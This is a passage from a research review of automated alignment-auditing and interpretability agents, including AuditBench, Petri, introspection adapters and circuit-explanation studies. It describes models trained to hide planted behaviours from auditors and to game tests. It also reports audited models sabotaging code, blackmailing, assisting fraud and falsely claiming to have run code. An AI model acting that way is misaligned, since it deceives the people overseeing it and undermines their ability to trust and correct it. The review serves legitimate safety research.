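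The other finding that the paper presents as novel is that the reward model favours invented content. The researchers followed this up by writing a broader description themselves, covering answers with subtly false details about an event that never happened. The reward model clearly favoured these answers, while the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of comparisons. The paper's summary of past work already lists hallucination among the things reward models are known to reward, so this looks like a new instance of a known kind of failure. It is still worrying, because training on such scores could teach a model to make things up convincingly.

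Wang and colleagues tested what the search might miss by planting preferences for answers that open with a word like "Sure", for section headings and for lists. The proposing model did best when only some of the sample answers had the attribute, because it could then compare answers with and without it. It also often proposed openings like "Sure" even when random noise almost hid their effect on the scores, which suggests that it partly guessed from what it already knew about reward models. These results are rough because each condition had only ten trials. The search covered a single family of reward models, and the researchers doubt that it found everything.

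### Six mechanisms from 50 pairs

The most recent attempt, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), trained small language models to read two answers and name what made a reward model prefer one of them. The small models first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o, and then from experiments that tested explanations. If the explanation was "more formal wording", for example, another model made the lower-scoring answer more formal and the higher-scoring one less formal. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell, and further training favoured explanations that passed.

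On new pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, 43% to 45% of the trained models' explanations passed in both directions, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half failed at least one of the two edits, so no explanation should count as a finding until someone has tested it.

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for how RM-Mistral-7B scored 50 pairs of answers, filtered the explanations by experiment and merged those that remained into six mechanisms. The last column of the table gives the nearest bias that was already known.

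| Mechanism | What the answer does | Nearest known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing at greater length | Length |
| Polished prestige style | Uses formal or technical wording | Writing style |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the user's details or feelings | Length, sycophancy |
| Scope broadening | Adds related uses that nobody asked about | Length |
| Assertive decisiveness | Sounds more definite | Overconfidence |
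| Quantified uncertainty | Adds precise figures for its own uncertainty | Confidence |

Most of these are familiar biases described more exactly. He and colleagues argue that the extra detail is useful, and offer some evidence. They retrained RM-Mistral-7B on examples in which the worse answer showed one of the mechanisms, and its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from extra training in general and a smaller part from targeting the mechanisms.

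Quantified uncertainty, or hedging with numbers, seems to raise an answer's score here. Reward models usually mark down hedging, as the plain wrong answers in the study by Fein and colleagues showed, so someone who knew only this pattern would have predicted the opposite. In the published example, the answer claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" in an estimate, a figure with no basis in the question.

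Length may still account for some of this. Five of the six example rewrites are longer than the original answer, including the one with the invented percentages. In the experiments, the rewriting model was instructed to keep the length as close as possible to the original, but it is difficult to add a caveat without adding words.

He and colleagues included two datasets in the models' training specifically to cover known ways of fooling reward models. They did not limit the explanations to a list of categories, but the training examples included the familiar ones.

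Another 2026 method, BiasScope, explicitly starts from known biases. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model inserts a few of these biases into answers, checks where a judging model fails, and then searches for related biases.

People have continued to find biases without automating the search for ideas. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology to show that ten open reward models differ in the human values they favour. Fein and colleagues report two biases as new, one towards answers in a particular position and one towards or against the writing style of particular language models. Three of their five reward models come from the Skywork-V2 family, in which the automated search found the triple spaces, but neither group reports what the other found.

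## Can an agent identify a hidden behaviour without being told what it is?

The searches for biases in decision tasks and reward models followed steps that researchers had set in advance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that chooses its own steps, again on planted faults. They trained 56 language models to each have a hidden behaviour, gave the agent various tools for investigating them, and counted how often it identified the behaviour.

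Each of the 14 behaviours is planted in four models. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

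Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations in which the assistant displays it. The other half learned it from invented documents describing PRISM-4 as having it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train all the models not to admit to the behaviour. Their March 2026 post reports that before this training, the document-trained models admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The more effective method reduced both rates to 2% or less, so simply asking a model trained this way rarely reveals its behaviour.

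### What the agent knows at the start

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the subject model, and in most runs it gets one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words), it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares these with the true description of the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess captures it. The agent had 16 runs on each subject model with each set of tools, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

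The agent's instructions don't name the behaviour and, unlike SAIA's, don't list categories to try. A correct answer is therefore new in the weakest sense. The instructions do say that the researchers inserted a "specific misaligned behavior", that it is reproducible, and that it would matter if the model were in use. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know any of this. The instructions also include good advice to consider several hypotheses at once and to test a suspected trigger against a similar prompt and a neutral one before writing it down.

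Three of the extra tools get the subject model to produce something other than an ordinary reply. One has it continue plain text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue an answer from a supplied opening. In the basic version of each tool, the agent writes the inputs itself. In what the paper calls the scaffolded version, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

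| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text, many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| User's messages, many varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Supplied openings, many varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

(The March post gives about 37% for ordinary chat. The researchers later found an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.)

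The plain-text tool's 58.0% average depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. The four groups are the same size, so its average on the conversation-trained models must be about 31%. The gap makes sense because the researchers generated 40,000 documents for each behaviour, and a model that continues plain text may reproduce the descriptions of itself that it was trained on. Accidental faults don't come with such descriptions, so the conversation-trained models are probably the better guide to them. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

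### Tools that read the model's internals

Five of the tools use the subject model's activations. Two push the activations in a chosen direction while the model answers, and the agent sees the altered answer next to the normal one. The other three turn activations into readable text. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels, the logit lens shows which words the model would predict from a middle layer, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in sentences.

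These tools helped most on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, it stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one of the two steering tools did best, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder added little on any type of model.

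There were exceptions for single behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. With the activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools that had no access to the model's internals. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so these results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

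### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because agents neglect tools that work. Agents never called the basic plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On the document-trained models, the scaffolded version of the tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but agents with the basic version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

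Agents also follow false leads. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the subject model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the planted behaviours. Agents without the summaries almost never raised self-preservation.

Even clear evidence doesn't always lead agents to the right hypothesis. One hidden behaviour is writing code that passes the listed tests for an impossible problem without solving it. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem with tests attached.

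This last difficulty matters most for failures that nobody anticipated. Checking whether a model games its tests is easy once someone has suggested it, but an agent that has only a list of features about programming formats must think of the idea itself. A stronger backbone model might do this more often, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The backbone in their study, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not the strongest model available at the time.

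### Why many varied prompts helped

The basic and scaffolded versions of a tool do the same thing to the subject model, so the gain of 17 to 23 points comes from how the inputs are written and how many there are. The 25,000-token limit counts only what the agent writes, not what its tools return, so one short call to a scaffolded tool gives the agent up to 100 attempts that it would otherwise have to write one by one.

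The second model's instructions also include a hint that the agent's don't. They describe the planted behaviour as not harmful or toxic but related to "more general worries we might have about AI safety and alignment". Some of the gain may come from this hint rather than from variety, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The tools worked best on the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. Chat alone rarely exposed this behaviour, since an agent has little reason to claim that it works at Anthropic. When the scaffolded tool had the subject model write users' messages, some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then tried users from different AI companies, saw the difference in treatment, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It got the idea from the subject model's own output, much as a vision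 agent gets its first lead from exemplars. But demonstrations of the planted behaviour made up half of the training conversations for one of these models. A fault caused by a handful of odd examples among millions would leave a much fainter trace.

### Petri and its starting instructions

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that audits a model by holding conversations with it. A person gives the tool seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore. One language model turns each seed into a multi-turn conversation with the model being audited, and another scores the result. Anthropic ran the tool on 14 leading models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

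For AuditBench, the researchers ran Petri with 106 default seeds, three times on each subject model, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. Most seeds give the model a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours, but Petri still helped agents identify models that defer to users who are wrong. Agents with its summaries identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. For the models that withhold information to protect animals, the summaries reduced correct identifications from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Selecting only the 50 highest-scoring conversations may have made this drop larger, since a mild oddity could appear in many conversations without any of them reaching the agent.

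Petri, as used here, has some of the weaknesses of a fixed list of concepts, because it starts only from situations already in its library. It can improvise within a situation, so the conversation may go somewhere the seed's author didn't expect. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested. AuditBench used the first version, so its results don't show how much the larger library helps.

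### What ten guesses leave untested

A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, and the agent doesn't have to pick the most likely one. With real models, someone would have to check all ten guesses.

With ten guesses, an agent could also succeed on some models by giving stock answers. Suppose it never contacted the subject model and always submitted the same ten common worries about chatbots, including flattery, excessive agreement and encouraging emotional attachment. These three are among the 14 planted behaviours, so it would succeed on 12 of the 56 models, or 21%. By comparison, the average across all tools on the hardest group of models was 22.2%. The agents were clearly not just reciting a list, because their results changed so much with the tools, but a run without any contact would be a useful baseline.

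Sheshadri and colleagues chose behaviours that can be described in a sentence and that people who work on AI safety already worry about. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but it means that the benchmark, like the planted vision dependencies, can't contain a new kind of failure. *Distill to Detect* (2026) narrows the task further. It reuses AuditBench's agent and Petri on models with planted preferences for things like owls or Fanta, and tells both to look for a preference without saying for what.

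The scoring can even penalise a real discovery. Llama had quirks before the researchers planted any, and the researchers did not remove them. An agent that accurately reported one of these but missed the planted behaviour would fail. The instructions also list things that are "definitely not the quirk", including garbled text and formatting artefacts. An agent that followed these instructions would have dismissed the reward model's preference for triple spaces.

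The study found a fault nobody had planted. After the first round of experiments, the researchers had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for anything odd apart from the planted behaviour. It found that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger concealment training. They did this because about 11% of the examples in that training mistakenly taught the model to write a user's message. In the worst model, retraining cut the share of test answers flagged for the fault from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

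The agent missed the evidence in its own conversations, but a separate reader with a more open question found it. That reader also reported other oddities, which the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts.

### Better tools for the same agent

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AuditBench's agent a new tool in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama and trained one small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The add-on also works on models outside its training set. The agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The 53% is lower than the 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the models,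 and the new tool's lead may be smaller than it looks.

Shenoy and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the problem of unplanted faults. The add-on learns to report what has changed since a known starting point, but a fault in a released model is usually there before any auditor begins. They therefore trained add-ons on two models that already had an AuditBench behaviour, without teaching the add-ons to report it. The models never described the behaviour without an add-on, but did so in 8% and 10% of answers with one. The rates were 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the behaviour afterwards.

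The add-on gives the agent better evidence but doesn't improve its reasoning. None of the later work described here reruns AuditBench with a more capable model driving the agent, so it is unknown how much of the 35.5% reflects the small model used.

### Unplanted problems in released models

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds many probing conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. The most surprising result from an auditing agent on a real model came during the audit of Claude Opus 4, when this agent found what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drifted into gratitude and mystical or meditative language. Nobody had planted this, and an auditor's checklist from that time is unlikely to have included it,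 so there is a good case that it was a new kind of behaviour. Whether it is a failure is debatable, since it does no obvious harm. It is also difficult to say how much credit the agent deserves, because people were auditing the same model.

The same project's investigator agent did less well on real models. According to *When AI Snitches*, an account of the work by the software vendor Maxim AI, the agent found two general ways of getting harmful answers from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but missed subtler problems that Anthropic had documented for Claude 4, such as blackmail.

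Most other audits of released models began with a list of worries. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for misuse. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) reports that leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data in simulated work, using scenarios that people had devised in advance. Finding such serious faults in a particular model is valuable, but they are at most new instances of kinds of failure that people had already anticipated.

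In practice, people work alongside such agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on three models trained to openly sabotage the company and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The result doesn't show what the agent would have found alone, or whether the process would catch sabotage that nobody had planted.

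Anthropic (2026) also used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In these autoencoders, one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can contain false claims, so an auditor has to check them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but found that training an autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

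*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that did not use an agent. In that work, Chowdhury and colleagues evolved large numbers of prompts to make open models misbehave. They found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model, to claim that it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Those negative results suggest that the researchers had specified the behaviours themselves and used the search to find prompts that triggered them.

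Kane and colleagues look for hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. They train a small, random part of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. When only 5% of these weights could change, Qwen's false claims about code reached 64% of the level they reached when all of them could change. The corresponding figure was 0% for both anger and drugs. Before this training, the researchers' own test prompts had shown no sign of the false claims. With this method, an auditor would not have to guess when a model misbehaves, but someone would still have to suspect the behaviour and write the examples.

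## Does the agent learn from its experiments or from what it already knows?

An agent can work out an explanation from the subject model's responses, or it can guess one from what its backbone model learned in training. Both methods can produce the same correct report, but an agent that only guesses will probably miss failures unlike any described in its backbone's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) looks for signs of guessing in an agent that explains circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together perform one task. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information between words, and the rest are MLPs, which process the information at a single word.

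### Six published circuits

The researchers collected six analyses in which people had already identified a circuit's components, grouped them and described what each group does. The best-known one concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and its circuit has 18 attention heads in six groups.

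The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains one component at a time, starting from 20 example sentences. It can see which words a head attends to and which next word the component's output favours. It can also swap in the component's output from a different sentence and measure how the prediction changes. In each round, it writes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. Afterwards, Claude groups the components with similar roles, and a judge, GPT-5, matches each explanation to one of the human descriptions of that circuit.

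In one run on an IOI head, the agent noticed that the head attends to the person who isn't doing the giving. It then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't respond to companies.

Across all runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and explained each component in a single pass. The simpler system did about as well. Both systems agreed with the human descriptions often but not consistently.

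One possible reason is that the agent also starts with results from ten of the sentences, and those results may be enough, as the ready-made inputs were for FIND's hidden-concept functions.

The scoring may also hide the benefit of experiments. The judge only picks which of two to seven human descriptions is closest to the agent's, so the agent gets no credit for discovering that a head ignores companies. One of the six circuits completes phrases like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. People sorted its components into two groups, which happen to be the eight attention heads and the four MLPs, so an agent could score well on this circuit just by knowing what heads and MLPs usually do.

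Another study seems to show a clear benefit from experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise one-shot descriptions of features inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the original description and the revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

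However, up to four revisions competed against one original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. In the larger of the two Gemini tests, the original won for 20.5% of features and each of the four revisions won for 17.5% to 24.5%, close to the 20% expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original did better than chance. Single cases are more convincing. For example, one original description mentioned talk about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French.

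### Recall and informed guesses

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1, without tools or web access, what it knew about the IOI circuit. The model listed the components by layer and number. The published part of its answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups and contains two mistaken entries.

Claude's prior knowledge of the task would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. Its answers also contained errors, although it had effectively seen the solution. One of the few clues was that the single-pass system called a head a "name mover", the term the original paper had introduced.

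GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. In the published run, the agent's summary begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge saw those numbers, it could have matched some explanations from memory.

An agent can also guess well without having memorised anything. In another of the six tasks, a model reads a list of which object is in which box and then must complete "Box Z contains the". Claude said it did not recognise this circuit, but it still suggested that the model links each object to its box, looks up the box in the question and copies the object to the end, which is broadly what the published analysis found. The task can be done in a limited number of sensible ways, and anyone who knows how language models work could list a few.

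Haklay and colleagues present these answers as examples and don't have the judge score them, so it is unclear how much of its score the agent could have earned without running any experiments.

### Scrambling the results

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers corrupted it. For each tool result on the IOI task, they made a randomly shuffled copy and gave the systems a mixture of the two:

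(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The parameter α sets how much the results are shuffled, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (entirely shuffled). The researchers tested 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds. The accuracy of both the agent and the single-pass system hardly changed up to 0.7 and then fell clearly.

The fall shows that the systems weren't simply reciting the published answer, because recitation would have worked just as well with shuffled results. But memory may still have played a part, since a system that knows the answer may abandon it when the data look like nonsense.

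The steady accuracy up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary", and the shuffled copy moves that 80% to a random word. At an α of 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 24% and the random word gets about 56%, so anyone who saw only this sentence would pick the wrong word. But if the shuffling differs between sentences, the false peak moves each time, while the smaller peak always falls on the recipient. A careful reader of ten sentences could find the pattern without having heard of the circuit, though someone who already knew to look for the recipient would probably find it sooner.

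Running the same test on a circuit that Claude can't recall would help show whether Claude relies on memory of the published answer. If accuracy held up to 0.7 there as well, memory could not explain the result.

Reversing the evidence is more informative than blurring it, because the agent's memory and the data then support different answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used this approach to test agents that analyse biological data. For each of 18 questions, Zhang and Li made versions of the data in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. They counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was missing and switched to the other answer when it was reversed.

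Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that answered the question. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". On ten tasks where the evidence had been reversed, the agents followed that evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93% when the names were hidden. So the agents could read the data but often trusted what they already knew about the genes instead.

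These were multiple-choice questions about cells, so the percentages don't apply to interpretability agents, but the method could. On the IOI task, researchers could label one attention head's results with another head's number. If the agent described the head it had read about under that number, instead of the head that produced the results, it would be relying on memory.

### When the human answer is weak

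Some of the agent's disagreements with published analyses were evidence against those analyses. In the IOI circuit of another small model, Pythia-160M, people had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but it does not describe what the head did in most of the examples.

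The box task has a similar problem. The published analysis assigns 40 heads to a group that fetches the correct object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%.

These cases are the best evidence in the study that the agent learned something from its experiments, since an agent repeating the published labels would have agreed with them. They also show that scoring an agent by its agreement with people can penalise it for being right. AuditBench's scoring has the same weakness.

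### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the part of each head that determines where it attends and, separately, the part that determines what it copies. They use the average change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. They then score each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits they tested.

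| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping and mostly worse than people, and neither was consistently ahead. The measure helps with unreliable human labels but not with memorisation, because an agent that had memorised the human groups would get the human score. It also checks only which heads belong together, so a tight group with a wrong description would still score well. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

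### What a fair test of discovery needs

A test of whether an agent learns from its experiments should have answers that are unpublished, or at least too obscure to guess. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It gives agents a concept, such as "cat" or "Portuguese", and asks them to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 features inside a Gemma 2 model. The agents have no internet access. Some of the reference features are public, so an agent might recall them, but it couldn't guess a feature's number from the concept's name.

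The agents sometimes used evidence well and sometimes misread it. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", got strong responses to both, and rejected the feature because it was detecting the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, the same model chose a feature that had responded more strongly to its English test sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese one (3.81). The best agent, built on Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for the reference features. These results are good evidence that current agents can learn from experiments, but they don't show that agents can think of what to look for, because the researchers supplied the concept.

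A fair test also needs a baseline in which the same backbone gets the same instructions but can't run experiments or see any results. The single-pass system doesn't qualify because it sees real data. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies a similar control to tools that describe a model's activations in words. On some tasks, the describing model did just as well with only the original text and no activations, so success on those tasks didn't show that the tool could read activations.

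Finally, the test should give credit for how the agent reached its answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of science agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model. In 68% of the transcripts, an agent collected a result but did not use it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the steps. The tasks were mostly in chemistry and materials science.

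Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning it. One project it checked was an AI agent's attempt to replicate the IOI analysis. The replicating agent reported that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, but the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the replicating agent remembered the published conclusion.

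Another way is to have the agent record its reasons as it works. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that links every change in an agent's confidence to a particular piece of evidence. A comparison agent without the protocol spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs.

Such transcripts are useful, but they can't show whether an agent learned from its experiments or relied on what it already knew. As Zhang and Li point out, two agents could write identical transcripts on the original data and still respond differently if the data changed. Telling them apart therefore requires running them on changed data.

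### From circuits to shortcuts

Memorised answers are less of a concern in the main vision test. Li and colleagues built the 130 benchmark models for their 2025 paper, and SAIA's backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already available in 2024, so its training data can't have included the answers. A newer backbone might have been trained on them, because the paper lists every planted dependency. AuditBench's hidden behaviours are public too. Rerunning these tests with better models would show how far agents have progressed, but the agents would also be more likely to recall the answers.

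Informed guessing is probably a bigger problem for shortcuts than for circuits, because almost anyone could guess that a model associates teachers with classrooms, while few people could say what a particular attention head does. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with descriptions based on exemplars, but not with guesses made from the object's name alone. That baseline would need the same prompt as SAIA, including its list of bias categories.

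The benchmark's pairs of models with opposite dependencies are a partial safeguard against guessing. An agent that guessed from the object's name would give the same answer for both models in a pair and be right about at most one. SAIA's results on the reversed models suggest that it does some guessing but also learns from its experiments.

Shortcuts are easier to test than circuits because researchers can check a claim about a shortcut on new inputs without knowing the right answer in advance. A guess that passes a careful test is useful whether it came from the experiments or from what the backbone already knew. But the source matters when the aim is to find failures that nobody anticipated, because the backbone has the least to recall about those. The reward model's preference for triple spaces is the clearest example so far of an idea that came from the data.

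## How often could a reported failure be false?

Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for MAIA, SAIA or a similar agent on unaltered vision models. This rate is how often an agent reports a dependency when the model has none.

The existing tests could not have measured how often an agent reports a failure in a model that has none. All 130 of SAIA's benchmark models have a planted dependency, and Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in every AuditBench model. SAIA would probably report a dependency even on a model without one, because it returns its closest conclusion when none passes the check. Its instructions also define its task as revealing biases and require a description of the bias, with no set wording for finding nothing. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on testing explanations, states that it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours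 carry over to natural ones.

Nobody has a complete list of an unaltered model's real faults to check a report against. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) gives this as a reason false-positive rates are hard to measure for methods that look for groups of misclassified images.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the introspection adapter, an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They used seven models with planted behaviours and one trained only on ordinary instructions and answers. Across the eight models, 59% of the answers described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match the right one. A new add-on, trained separately for each model, reduced this to 29%. On the model with nothing planted, most of the introspection adapter's wrong answers were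 invented quirks. These models were describing themselves, so the figures are not error rates for agents that run experiments. However, an agent that used the introspection adapter would have to filter out many false leads.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning attempts at a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Anthropic's blind audit, in which a person worked with an agent, cleared both harmless models it tested. But two models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a process that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

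### Why surprising reports need more evidence

The share of an agent's reports that are false depends on the false-positive rate of its check, but it also depends on how many of the agent's hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses with a check that passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If 20 are true, it reports about 16 real dependencies and 4 false ones, so about a fifth of its reports are wrong. If only 5 are true, it reports about 4 real dependencies and 5 false ones, so more than half are wrong.

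A guess that a model relies on backgrounds is often right, because many models do. A guess that it relies on the direction of shadows is more likely to be wrong. If both guesses pass the same check, the report about shadows still deserves less confidence, so a second test matters most for failures that nobody anticipated.

### Pictures that change too much

Agents such as MAIA depend on other models to make their test images. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the image editor poorly handles changes that depend on where objects are in the picture, as well as unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. The image generator often attaches a property to the wrong object. These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion. Because the editor handles unusual changes poorly, it is probably least reliable for testing unusual hypotheses.

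An edit that also changes something other than its target can make a model appear to depend on a feature when it doesn't. For example, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. But a prompt for a scientist in a laboratory may also produce a lab coat, safety glasses and bright white light, and CLIP could be responding to those instead. An edit that fails completely can hide a real dependency.

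Suppose CLIP responded only to the coat, scoring pictures with a coat 0.22 and pictures without one 0.16. The generator draws a coat in nine of ten laboratory pictures and in two of ten pictures set elsewhere. The averages are then about 0.21 and 0.17, and "relies on laboratories" correctly predicts 17 of the 20 scores. The explanation would have a predictiveness score of 0.85 even though it was wrong about the cause.

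Li and colleagues tell the model that writes SAIA's prompts to test only one possible bias per image, so that causes don't get mixed up. This helps with the wording of the prompts, but the image generator can still add details that weren't requested, such as a coat when the prompt mentions only a laboratory.

Using real photographs removes the image generator's biases but not real-world associations, such as scientists often wearing coats in laboratories. Real photographs can also introduce new differences, which is one reason to be cautious about SAIA's crosswalk finding.

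### Stopping at the first confirmation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea and neglect evidence against it. MAIA showed this bias most clearly when it based a label on the underwater picture alone.

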